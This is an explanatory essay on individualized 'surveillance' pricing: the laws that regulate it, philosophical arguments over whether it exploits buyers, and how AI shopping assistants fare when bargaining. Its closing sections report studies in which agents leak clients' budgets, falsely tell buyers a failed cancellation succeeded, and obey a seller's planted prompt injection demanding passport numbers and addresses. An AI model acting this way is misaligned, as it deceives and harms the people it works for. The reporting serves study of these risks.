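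The act also limits what a seller may charge people who use their rights. If a shopper tells a business to stop selling their data, the business may not raise the shopper's price unless the difference is reasonably related to what the data are worth to the business. Suppose Shop B, which charged members 100 dollars for a basket and non-members 108, moved a member to the higher price for opting out. It would have to show that the data were worth about 8 dollars a basket. Companies that sell pricing tools claim to raise revenue by 2 to 5 percent, or 2 to 5 dollars on a 100-dollar basket.

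By May 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta hadn't released any results from the inquiry he opened under this law in January, according to *Why surveillance pricing bans are suddenly gaining traction this year*. His settlement with General Motors that month shows that violating the purpose limit can bring a large penalty, though the company had sold the data to brokers and hadn't used it to set its own prices. Legislators tried to strengthen the act with a bill banning the sale of sensitive data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*.

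Under the European Union's GDPR, by contrast, a company needs a legal ground before it can use personal data. Consent is one ground, and it must be freely given, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests", but people may then object, and if they do, the company must stop using their data for direct marketing such as the coffee coupons.

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that individualized prices could have such effects if, for example, they are so high that they effectively bar someone from a good or service. A car insurance premium that keeps someone from driving might qualify, but an extra three dollars on a bag of coffee would not. Even when a price qualifies,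 a company may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, although the person can ask for human review.

The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalization, among other things. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to affect prices for some time.

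China regulates the price difference itself. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids companies that use personal data to make automated decisions from imposing unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The rule responds to a common complaint in China that apps charge regular customers more than new ones. It is less clear which differences are unreasonable. Antitrust guidelines from the same year, which apply to dominant platforms, accept special offers to new users for a reasonable period. A separate regulation, in force since July 2024, forbids sellers from charging different prices for the same thing under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge. The private coffee coupon could violate this regulation, since customers who pay 15 dollars don't know that someone else paid 12.

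### Which protections a shopper can give up

Maryland's protection is the easiest to waive. The law doesn't apply to a price offered to someone who agrees to provide personal data in exchange for it. According to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026), the ban on higher prices holds unless the consumer consents or another exception applies. The law defines consent as the state's privacy law does. But a store has little reason to ask for consent, because the loyalty exemption requires only that the shopper enroll.

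Consent also lifts most of the limits that privacy laws place on individualized pricing. Californians can agree to a new use of their data, and Europeans can explicitly agree to automated decisions but keep the right to contest the result.

New Jersey lets shoppers agree to much less. They can join a loyalty program with uniform discounts, and they can let the store reuse their data for another purpose, but the law has no exemption for an individualized price that a shopper has agreed to, so even the supermarket's one-screen consent request would not make its individualized prices legal there. New York City's bill and Seattle's ordinance also exempt types of discount, not individual agreements. China's ban on unreasonable differences has no exception for consent either, although its 2024 regulation permits some differences that the consumer knows about.

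A law that shoppers cannot waive takes a choice away from those who would trade their records for a lower price, but it also protects people who never consented. Under a law like Maryland's, the film seller could still sign up some buyers for individualized prices and charge the rest more. Uniform terms make that harder, because the other buyers can also join the program and pay the lower price.

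## Whether pricing by inferred willingness to pay exploits people

New Jersey doesn't let shoppers agree to an individualized grocery price, even if they understand and want it. That rule is easiest to defend if such a price can wrong people who accept it, as critics claim when they call the practice exploitative.

### How a trade can help someone and still exploit them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Its main example is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker agrees to the price, and both hiker and seller end up better off than if they had never met. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that such a trade can still be exploitative, because the hiker does worse than in a fair trade. If a fair price is $5, the seller has taken $995 too much.

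This explanation depends on what counts as a fair price. Wertheimer proposed the price that the water would fetch in a competitive market where neither side was under undue pressure or short of information. Splitting the gain equally would give the wrong answer here, because a hiker who values staying alive at $1 million keeps 99.9 percent of the gain and so would count as exploiting the seller.

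John Locke drew a similar line in 1695. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a famine than in Ostend because that was the going rate in Dunkirk, as long as buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100. The corn price resembles dynamic pricing, since everyone in Dunkirk pays it, while the anchor price is individualized, because the merchant bases it on what this captain will pay at this moment.

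Taken literally, Wertheimer's conditions are too strict because they would count ordinary, acceptable transactions as exploitation. Professors earn a living from knowing things their students don't, and someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but neither the professor nor the seller does anything wrong. The severity and source of the pressure on the buyer also seem to matter.

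### If refusing to sell would wrong nobody

Suppose someone drives a truck of generators to a town after a hurricane and sells them at twice the usual price. Most people do nothing for the town, and nobody blames them. The buyers are better off than if the seller had done nothing too, so it is hard to see how the seller has acted worse than everyone else. Philosophers call this argument the non-worseness claim. Zwolinski (2009), in *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, uses it to argue that price gouging is permissible, though not that gougers are virtuous. But he has written that it would be exploitative to demand a stranded person's entire net worth for a rescue.

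Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies with an example. If you bake a cake alone, you can give your neighbour as small a slice as you like. But if your neighbour bakes it with your oven and ingredients, part of the cake belongs to them. You were free to pick another baker, but that doesn't entitle you to decide how much this one gets.

Kates writes about workers, and his argument fits shoppers less well. The gain from a sale depends on both the buyer and the seller, but Kates relies on the intuition that people have a claim to what they produce, and a shopper hasn't produced anything. He also doesn't need to say how large a shopper's share of that gain should be.

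The non-worseness claim is a weaker defense of individualized pricing than of the generator seller, because it applies only if the seller has a right not to deal with the buyer at all. A hotel that is open to the public and has an empty room arguably has no right to turn a guest away for being bereaved. If so, the hotel can't defend a surcharge by saying it could have refused the guest. The claim also requires that the trade harm nobody else, but when some of the film buyers shared their data, the others had to pay 2 more.

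Even if a trade is exploitative, banning it could leave the victim worse off. The generator seller might stay at home if the law capped the price. But Wertheimer pointed out that a seller with a monopoly may accept a lower price. A hotel that spends 40 dollars to service a room would rather rent it for 150 than leave it empty, so if surcharges for mourners were banned, they would probably pay less and still get the room.

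### The arguments against the practice

Miller complains in *What Do We Worry About When We Worry About Price Discrimination?* that debates over using personal information in pricing often treat it as a single concern. Critics make several separate arguments, and each has a different reply.

Some object that the seller takes an unfair share of the gain. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, imagines a shop selling milk at $5 a gallon to Bill, who would pay $20, and Alex, who would pay $4. Only Bill buys, and he keeps a surplus of $15. If the shop learns what each would pay and charges that, it sells to both for a total of $24, and neither keeps any surplus. Steinberg argues that markets exist partly to leave people with a surplus they can spend on developing new interests, and that if every seller took all of it, people would have as little to spare as in a barter economy.

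This argument holds only if sellers' estimates are accurate and competition is weak. Steinberg assumes that rival sellers who know Bill's limit would all charge him $20. But rivals with equally good data can undercut one another, and in Rhodes and Zhou's model buyers often gained from this. The objection therefore applies mainly to sellers without effective rivals. Even then, Elegido (2011) points out in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination* that some products can't exist unless some people pay more than others, and that a seller who charges unequal prices for this reason may earn only an ordinary return. One example is the film that costs 20 to make and can earn only 18 at a uniform price.

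A different complaint is that the seller uses knowledge the buyer would never have given for that purpose. In *Will Pricing Algorithms Spell the End of the Fair Market Price?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Alexandra Frye, who works on the ethics of technology, describes two visits to a market stall. On one, the vendor judges that she is a tourist and starts high, and they haggle. On the other, the vendor already knows her income, her hotel, what she has paid for similar things, and that she hates confrontation. If she walks away, the next stall has the same information and quotes the same price. Hepner made a similar point to the Senate, saying that fairness partly means not exploiting superior access to information.

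Sellers have always known things their customers don't, but pointing this out doesn't answer a complaint about how they got the information. A better reply is that the complaint is about misuse of data rather than exploitation. Suppose a pharmacy buys two people's medical records without their permission and gives one a discount and the other a surcharge. Both can complain about the records, but only the one who paid the surcharge has lost money. Misusing data is wrong whatever the price, and it becomes part of exploitation when the seller uses the data to charge an unfair price.

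Critics also object to sellers who target need and urgency. The philosopher Robert Goodin argues that people should protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable, and not take advantage of them. The usual reply is that high prices in a crisis do some good. Locke said that merchants need good markets to cover their losses in bad ones, and that if corn were cheap in Dunkirk, speculators would buy and resell it. These reasons justify a high price for everyone much better than a high price for one person. When a hotel charges one mourner 70 dollars extra, other hotels don't learn that the town needs more rooms. And if the hotel charges the mourner the normal price, no speculator can resell the room.

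Another reply is that people would plan less if sellers had to go easy on those who plan badly. This has some force when a buyer forgot to pack lunch, but none when someone in the family has died. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, argue that judging whether an exchange is just requires weighing the non-worseness claim against whether the buyer's agreement is truly voluntary. Need alone doesn't make a sale wrong, though. A hotel doesn't exploit mourners by charging them the same 150 dollars as everyone else, even though it profits from their grief.

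The last argument is that individualized pricing treats equals differently. Marcoux (2006), in *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, quotes the economist Paul Krugman's objection that "some people pay more just because of who they are," and notes that it assumes treating buyers equally means charging them the same price. The Laboratorium's *A Brief Note on Price Discrimination* (2009) defends that assumption, describing impersonal prices as a kind of promise that sellers won't act on personal values such as racism.

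Elegido replies that a fair price doesn't become unjust because somebody else got a better deal. If a shop sells a book to everyone for a fair $20 and then lets one customer have it for $15, the others have lost nothing. Steinberg answers by imagining a shop that tells Bill it has calculated the most he would pay for a set of DVDs, $40, and will charge him that, while Alex will pay her limit of $16. A shop that sends such messages isn't treating Bill and Alex as equals. By contrast, anybody could have taken a time-limited offer, and the people who missed it know why they pay more.

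Elegido is right about the book, where everyone can see that the ordinary price is 20 dollars. His reply is harder to apply when every customer has a different price, because nobody can then say whether the price they paid was "itself fair."

### Poorer buyers and the haggling defense

Defenders also argue that individualized prices make people more equal in what they can buy and how much money they have left. When milk costs $5, Alex goes without it while Bill buys it and has $15 to spare. With individualized prices, Alex gets the milk and Bill has less money left. Steinberg accepts this benefit but notes that it comes partly from making Bill worse off. Alex gains nothing, like the buyer who values the film at 3 and pays 3.

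The other defense compares individualized pricing to haggling, which also produces different prices for different people. Some people, including the early Quakers, thought haggling wrong, but most people accept it, so critics need to explain how individualized pricing differs. Frye dislikes haggling but considers it fair, because a buyer can hide how keen they are, find out what others pay and walk away. Steinberg says something similar about auctions, where buyers pay different amounts but have a say in how high they go. An individualized price could meet this standard if the buyer could negotiate it and knew the ordinary price.

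### Testing the arguments on the FTC's cases

The FTC gives seven examples of hidden individualized prices that could break the law. The table covers six of them and adds a case in which a poor shopper pays less. The judgments assume that the other customers pay an ordinary price.

| What the seller does | Is the buyer in real need? | Could the buyer escape the surcharge if told? | Does the price exploit the buyer? |
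|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel charges more for a trip to a funeral | Yes | Often, if other hotels have rooms | Yes |
| A ride company charges more for a trip to hospital in an emergency | Yes, urgently | Rarely | Yes, most clearly |
| A delivery company charges more to people who can't leave home | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| A shop charges a recent crime victim more for a security camera | Often | Usually | Yes, if fear keeps the buyer from looking elsewhere |
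| A grocer charges more for milk when several children live in the home | Somewhat | Usually | Mildly |
| A ride company charges more to people without a rival's app | No | Yes, by installing one | Hardly, once the buyer knows |
| A shop charges a poor shopper less for a coat | Perhaps | There is no surcharge | No |

Suppose the hotel usually charges 150 dollars a night but asks 220 from a guest travelling to a funeral. By Wertheimer's standard, the guest overpays by 70 dollars. If a festival is in town and everyone pays 220, the guest loses just as much, but Locke would say the hotel has done nothing unjust, because 220 is now the going rate.

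The share of the gain is a poor test of exploitation, as the hospital ride shows. If a trip normally costs 20 dollars and the company charges a passenger with chest pains 80, the passenger still keeps nearly all the gain, since reaching the hospital is worth far more than 80 dollars. But the company has exploited the passenger by charging four times the ordinary fare to someone who can't wait. It also can't easily argue that refusing the ride would have been acceptable, because many people think it wrong to leave someone in mortal danger.

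The milk case undermines the argument that individualized prices take more from the rich. A family with several children will pay more for milk than a couple with the same income, but its money has to support more people. A surcharge of 60 cents a gallon on three gallons a week comes to about 94 dollars a year. Each purchase is a small wrong at most, because the parents can buy milk elsewhere if they know about the surcharge.

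In the last case, the coat normally sells for 60 dollars and costs the shop 30. The shop infers from a shopper's records that they have little money and offers it for 40. The shopper would have paid 45, so the shopper gains 5 and the shop gains 10. Nobody has taken unfair advantage of the shopper, who may still object to the shop guessing their income. Other customers lose only if the shop would otherwise have charged everyone less than 60. But a poor shopper without a car might pay more for groceries than a richer one, as the earlier example showed. Whether this kind of pricing helps or hurts poorer people therefore depends on whether the seller is responding to how little they can spend or to how few other places they can shop.

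### What people think is fair

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published surveys in which most people thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. Nearly all respondents condemned a landlord who raised a tenant's rent by more than planned after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move. The landlord's behavior resembles the anchor sale, and British insurers set prices for loyal customers the same way. But the shovel price increase resembles the corn sale, which Locke allowed. People also disapprove of price increases that apply to every buyer, so their disapproval alone can't show that individualized prices are exploitative.

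In a 2005 survey by Turow, Feldman and Meltzer, 87 percent of Americans disagreed that it is acceptable for an online store to charge people different prices for the same product within the same hour. The question didn't say why the prices differed, so respondents may also have been objecting to random price tests and coupons. Priester and colleagues (2020), whom the FTC quotes, provide more direct evidence against individualized pricing. People judged prices less fair when the seller based them on an individual's personal information than when it set them for groups using less identifying information.

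People's opinions can also directly affect whether personalized pricing does more good than harm, because feeling cheated makes them worse off. *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* (Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier claim that personalized prices do more good than a single price. In its simulations, a single price did better once people's sense of unfairness and dislike of surveillance were counted. That result depends on how much weight those feelings get, and feelings about prices change. Some shoppers resented fixed prices when they were new, but most now expect them.

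### What AI changes

Kahneman's landlord had to learn about one tenant's new job, but software can look for similar leverage over millions of customers at once. A seller can then profit from surcharges too small for most customers to contest. If a grocer overcharges a million families by $94 each a year, it collects $94 million, but few of those families would spend an afternoon trying to get their money back.

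AI can also make the reason for a price harder to find, even for the seller. A hotel's software might learn to charge more to people who search for florists and then book a single night in a small town at short notice, without anyone at the hotel realizing that they may be going to a funeral. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that someone exploits another person only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs that person. The hotel could check which customers its software charges most, so if it never does, its ignorance looks like negligence.

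Grochowski (2026), in *Algorithmic Price Fairness*, argues that older legal tools work badly against "hidden correlations and individualized baselines." A judge can recognize an unjust price for an anchor because anchors have a going rate, but if every buyer sees a different price, there may be no going rate for comparison. He proposes that sellers explain the main factors behind a price and give a usable reference price, and that consumers have a right to keep sensitive data out of pricing.

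The change most relevant to exploitation is that the seller's software can appear to be helping the buyer. For example, a hotel's chat assistant might ask what brings a guest to town, then raise the price when the guest mentions a funeral in the hope of getting a quiet room or a late checkout. Frye knew that the vendor at the stall wanted her money, so she could guard what she said, but the guest has no such warning. A clerk could do the same thing, but many would be ashamed to do it to a grieving person's face, and a hotel that uses software doesn't need to find a clerk who is willing.

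### Which arguments survive disclosure and consent

Suppose a seller shows the ordinary price beside the individualized one, explains how it calculated the difference, and has valid consent to use the data. The objection about misused knowledge then fails, because the buyer agreed to that use. The equal-treatment objection becomes weaker, since the buyer can take the ordinary price. It doesn't disappear, because Steinberg's message to Bill is already a full disclosure, and Steinberg thinks the disclosure makes the insult plainer. The objection about the share of the gain applies only if the buyer has no good alternative, and the buyer has one as long as the ordinary price remains available.

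Without that option, Steinberg's Bill could learn exactly how the shop worked out his $40 price and still have to pay it if no other shop sold the DVDs. In *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, Porat (2026) finds that requiring sellers to disclose prices based on past behavior may reduce overall welfare, while rights to erase data or opt out of its collection could increase it.

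The argument that individualized pricing exploits people in need holds up best, because even a perfect notice doesn't give a passenger with chest pains another way to reach the hospital. Agreeing to the price in an emergency shows only that the passenger prefers the ride to no ride.

Charging more in an emergency can be fair if the customer agreed to it beforehand. Suppose a ride company offers its customers a plan in January that takes 1 dollar off ordinary trips and adds 60 to emergency ones. Someone who takes a hundred ordinary trips and one emergency trip in a year saves 40 dollars. A healthy person with other ways to travel could sensibly accept, and the company would not be taking advantage of an emergency, because the customer agreed to the terms when they were free to refuse. The same offer is much worse for someone with a serious heart condition, who expects several emergencies a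 year, may have no other way to reach a hospital, and so is no freer to refuse in January than on the day of an emergency.

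## When an AI assistant shops and bargains for the buyer

In the transactions discussed so far, the software has worked for the seller. Buyers can now use a shopping assistant, an AI system that searches, compares, bargains or buys on their instructions. If a guest on the way to a funeral has an assistant book the room, the hotel doesn't need to learn about the funeral. But to do the job well, the assistant needs information about the guest that the hotel would also like to have, and it may pass that information on.

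### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a refurbished laptop for at most 400 dollars. A shop has a suitable one, which it bought for 300 dollars.

| Step | What the assistant does | How the shop could learn about the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Hears what the buyer needs and can spend | The company running the assistant passes the brief on |
| Search | Looks for shops that have the laptop | The search asks for laptops "under 400" |
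| Contact | Asks the shop about the laptop | The assistant states the limit, or describes the buyer well enough for the shop to guess it |
| Offers | Bids and responds to the shop's prices | The bids rise in a pattern that points to 400 |
| Acceptance | Agrees and pays | Taking 390 without a fight shows the shop that the limit was at least 390, which helps it next time |

Suppose a laptop cost the shop 300 dollars and the buyer would pay at most 400. Splitting the 100-dollar gain evenly gives a price of 350. If the shop learns the buyer's limit, it can ask 399 and refuse to move, and the buyer is still slightly better off accepting than walking away. The buyer then pays 49 dollars more than under an even split. The buyer loses nothing from the leak if the assistant knows that another shop sells the same laptop for 345 and is ready to buy it there.

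The fourth row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the buyer's budget is $400, and the assistant never mentions it but bids $340, then $370, then $385. The second increase is half the first, and if that pattern continues, the bids approach $400. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes randomizing the bids so that a small change in the budget barely changes the probability of any series of bids. This works best for hiding the difference between similar budgets, so a seller might still be able to tell a $400 budget from a $4,000 one.

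Sellers' software can already use such clues. In one run from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller model negotiated with three buyers at once over a baby product that cost the seller $18.75. The buyers had budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, but all three had to open with similar low bids, which hid the difference. Two never raised their bids. The seller sent its remaining messages to the third, which had the largest budget, and made the sale.

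### Whether assistants keep the limit secret

Many AI models reveal their client's limit when they negotiate. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by having them negotiate for invented clients over things like refunds, hospital bills and rent. The models told the other side the client's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. In one case, a model sought a credit from an internet provider for a customer who would accept no less than $145. It asked for $165 but revealed the limit by threatening a formal complaint if the provider offered less than $145, and it got exactly $145.

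Liu measured the cost of revealing the buyer's limit by having a simple rule-based program negotiate with and without one added sentence stating it. The program captured 70 percent of the best gain available to a faithful agent without the sentence and nothing with it. If the lowest price anyone could get for the laptop were 330 dollars, the buyer would pay 351 dollars without the sentence and 400 with it. When Liu added the sentence to two language models' messages, they lost about 30 percent of the available gain, or 21 dollars on the laptop, in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and still made a deal.

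The other side in these tests was a script that always exploited a disclosed limit. Actual language models are much worse at this, according to *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap groceries. Both sides named a price at the same time, for up to six rounds, and traded at the midpoint once the bids crossed. In some negotiations the seller knew the buyer's limit, while the buyer had only a rough range for the seller's cost. All five models settled on a lower price in these negotiations than when neither side knew the other's limit, although economic theory predicts a higher one. Converted to the laptop, the average price was 329 to 342 dollars when the seller knew the buyer's limit, and 347 to 360 when neither side knew the other's. The informed sellers opened with lower prices and conceded more, while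 buyers who didn't know the seller's cost opened with very low bids.

Sellers could remove this weakness through training. The researchers trained a small model to maximize its profit as a seller that knew the buyer's limit. With one training method, its prices rose by an amount equal to 47 percent of the gain from the sale, or 47 dollars on the laptop, and its average price ended up above the buyer's limit. A leaked limit may therefore cost the buyer little when the seller is an untrained chatbot, but a lot when a shop has built the chatbot for selling.

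A buyer's deadline can matter as much as their budget. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, buyers kept 71 percent of the gain when they were much more patient than the seller and 40 percent when they were much less patient. In the laptop example, those shares give prices of 329 and 360. An assistant that mentions the buyer's course starts on Monday gives the seller valuable information, even without naming a price.

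Telling an assistant to keep information private helps only a little. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested negotiations among several agents and found that an explicit privacy instruction reduced the share of information leaked by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withholding other details about the shopper seems to work better. In Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, when the assistant had a confidential budget but no description of the shopper, the seller-side estimate rose by 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget, compared with a full dollar when the assistant had a description but no budget figure. A buyer can therefore protect the limit by saying little else, but an assistant that knows nothing else about the buyer is also bad at choosing headphones. Alavi and Nozari suggest defenses with the same drawback, such as an intermediary that removes identifying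 details or combines many buyers' requests.

### Whether assistants settle too early

An assistant can also get a bad price without leaking any information. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test from May 2026, had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each buy a product from a seller played by Gemini 3 Flash. The seller always spoke first and asked for more than the buyer's limit. The two sides nearly always reached a deal, but at a price so close to the buyer's limit that the buyer captured almost none of the gain. GPT-4.1 barely tried to bargain, while the other three usually bargained diligently and still got poor prices. Instructions to fight for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, which captured an additional 12 percent of the gain.

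Buyers did far better in the grocery experiment, perhaps because both sides named a price at the same time. When the seller opens above the buyer's limit, a model that bargains the price down to just within budget has met its instructions and may stop. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same habit in older models. Nine models bargained with one another over cars, electronics and homes, and the buyer's model had one of five budgets. Models with the largest budgets tended to accept any price within them, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller. Some told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and then paid more than the list price.

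These results suggest giving the assistant a lower limit than the real one and raising it only if nothing turns up. A buyer willing to pay 400 who starts at 350 and later agrees to 360 loses a little time, but may pay 399 by giving the real limit at the start.

Assistants are also poor at comparing offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses that also had AI agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When a perfect search tool gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary keyword search, going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

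Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepting the third. In such a market, a shop gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. The tested models were all available by May 2026, and some were years old by then, so newer ones may bargain better.

### Weaker models and the people who use them

The best evidence on whether a weaker assistant costs its user money comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trading experiment among the company's staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then spent a week listing the items on the company's chat system, haggling and closing deals, and nobody could step in. In the market whose deals were honored, where everyone had the large model Claude Opus 4.5,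 the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. For the same item, a seller represented by Opus received $2.68 more, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, a saving of around 12 percent on the average price of about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay significantly less.

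The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a modest preference. But participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, which real shoppers never do, so they have even less chance of noticing. Anthropic sells the stronger model and has an interest in showing that it gets better deals.

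One agent in the experiment posted that it wanted a bike and had "up to $100" to spend. The seller asked $75 and accepted $65. The post revealed little, since everyone already knew that each participant had $100, but the outcome fits the finding that untrained models rarely exploit what they are told.

Among the older models Zhu tested, buyers with weak assistants paid only 1 to 2 percent more when they faced a strong seller, while weak sellers earned 7 to 14 percent less against a strong buyer. The average payment in that comparison was 1.4 million dollars, so homes dominate it and the figures are weak evidence about groceries. In a comparison that matters more for shoppers, the best and worst buyers' models got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart against the weakest seller. When the researchers kept the weakest buyer and changed the seller's model, the gap was 14.9 points. If this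 holds for newer models, a shop gains more by upgrading its model than a shopper can win back by upgrading theirs.

### How assistants could weaken individualized pricing

If an assistant cuts the cost of checking other shops from 4 dollars' worth of time to 10 cents, the surcharge a shop can safely add for a buyer who knows the usual price also falls from 4 dollars to 10 cents. The assistant can check every time, so it doesn't need a notice to prompt it. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) argues more broadly that assistants make new kinds of inquiry possible as well as making the old ones cheaper. The paper models shopping as a series of costly pass-or-fail checks, such as those a customer makes when hiring a caterer.

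An assistant could check an item's price twice, once through the buyer's account and once anonymously, and take the lower one. Shops would also lose behavioral signals, since an assistant doesn't linger over a product photo the way a tempted shopper does.

Buyers who would have received a discount lose it if they stay anonymous. An assistant could help them keep it by proving one fact, such as that the buyer is a student, and hiding the rest, as Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggested an intermediary could.

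All of this assumes that assistants compare offers, but Bansal and colleagues found that they mostly didn't. Users may not insist on comparisons either. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend on how people weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved, and someone who hates shopping may be willing to pay 10 dollars too much to avoid it.

### How assistants could strengthen it

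A shop has to guess a shopper's spending limit from clicks, but the company running an AI assistant may not have to, because the user has typed in the limit, the reason for the purchase and the deadline. If that company also sells goods or advertising, or shares users' instructions with merchants, sellers could learn far more about shoppers than they did from cookies.

Payments from merchants add a second problem. Suppose one shop sells the laptop for $345 and pays the assistant's company nothing, while another charges $360 and pays it $15 per sale. The company earns $15 by sending the user to the worse offer. Even a 5 percent commission from every shop rewards the company for higher prices. It earns $17.25 on a laptop sold for $345 and $20 on the same laptop sold for $400, so it makes $2.75 more when the user pays $55 more. Users could pay for the service themselves, and 46 percent of the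 Project Deal participants who answered said they would, though they were volunteers who worked at an AI company.

A user can't easily tell whom an assistant is working for, because the same model will serve either side depending on instructions that the user doesn't see. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (November 2026) proposes an experiment in which online shops would randomly give consenting visitors a general assistant that puts the buyer first, the same assistant with a merchant's sales instructions, or a model trained for sales. Researchers would compare the three on sales, revenue, returns, complaints, whether they disclosed the total cost, and how often they recommended something that didn't suit the customer. Nobody had run the experiment when the paper appeared.

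Sellers might also learn to recognize assistants. If a shop knows that a particular assistant tends to accept the first price within budget, it has an incentive to start with a high price for that assistant's users, even without any data about the individual buyer. People with cheap or old assistants would pay more, and the law might not treat the price as individualized.

### The dispute over Google's protocol

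In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a technical standard that lets AI shopping agents deal with retailers' systems. According to The Sling, a shopper can use it to search, choose and pay without leaving AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Lindsay Owens, who heads Groundwork Collaborative, one of the groups behind the Instacart study, warned on X that the protocol would bring surveillance pricing. Her post drew nearly 400,000 views, according to Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'* (2026).

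Owens had read Google's specifications and its roadmap, which listed an "upselling" feature that could help merchants promote more expensive items to shopping agents. Google replied that the user always chooses what to buy. TechCrunch's *A consumer watchdog issued a warning about Google's AI agent shopping protocol* reported Google's statement that Direct Offers, a pilot program in which merchants make special offers, could only lower a price or add something like free shipping. Google also said that its Business Agent could not change a retailer's prices based on an individual's data. PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* reported that Google also cited its existing merchant policies, and that one advertiser defended upselling as better suited to users' experience.

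Google's answer covers less than it seems to. A merchant whose tool can only lower prices can still raise the list price first, the same loophole as in Maryland's law. Google's statement about its own agent also doesn't cover what a retailer's software might do with information it receives through the conversation. Owens was criticizing plans, not prices anyone had paid. That August, she brought her wider complaint about AI pricing to a Senate subcommittee in *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026).

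Few rules deal specifically with purchases inside a chatbot. Laws on individualized prices still apply to sellers whether a person or an assistant does the buying, so Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". But lawmakers wrote those laws for a person looking at a page. New York requires sellers to put a notice beside the price, and if an assistant reads the page, the buyer learns of the notice only if the assistant mentions it. Companies also haven't settled how much of a purchase should happen in the chat. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when an assistant may buy without asking, cites an article that described OpenAI as making a "checkout retreat" that year.

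### What a faithful assistant would owe its user

The law on human agents is a reasonable starting point for judging AI assistants that bargain for buyers. Liu draws five duties from a standard American summary of that law: to be loyal, stay within the authority given, keep confidences, be candid and be diligent. Reaching a deal does not by itself satisfy any of them. In Liu's tests, 48 percent of the agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

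For a shopping assistant, confidentiality covers the buyer's price limit, deadline and anything else that shows how badly they want the product. Candor toward the buyer includes saying, before they rely on a recommendation, who pays the assistant's company and how much. It also includes reporting accurately what happened. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test with simulated platforms, agents that failed to cancel a subscription because the platform obstructed them often told the buyer they had succeeded.

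An assistant should also ask before it trades the user's data for a better price. The user sees a 5-dollar saving at once, but the harm from handing over a year of purchase history may come later and from another shop. Sellers can also try to get data by planting instructions in their messages, a trick known as prompt injection. One message in Liu's tests claimed that AI agents had to confirm the customer's passport number and home address as a compliance check, and the model supplied both. Models obeyed planted instructions in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained them.

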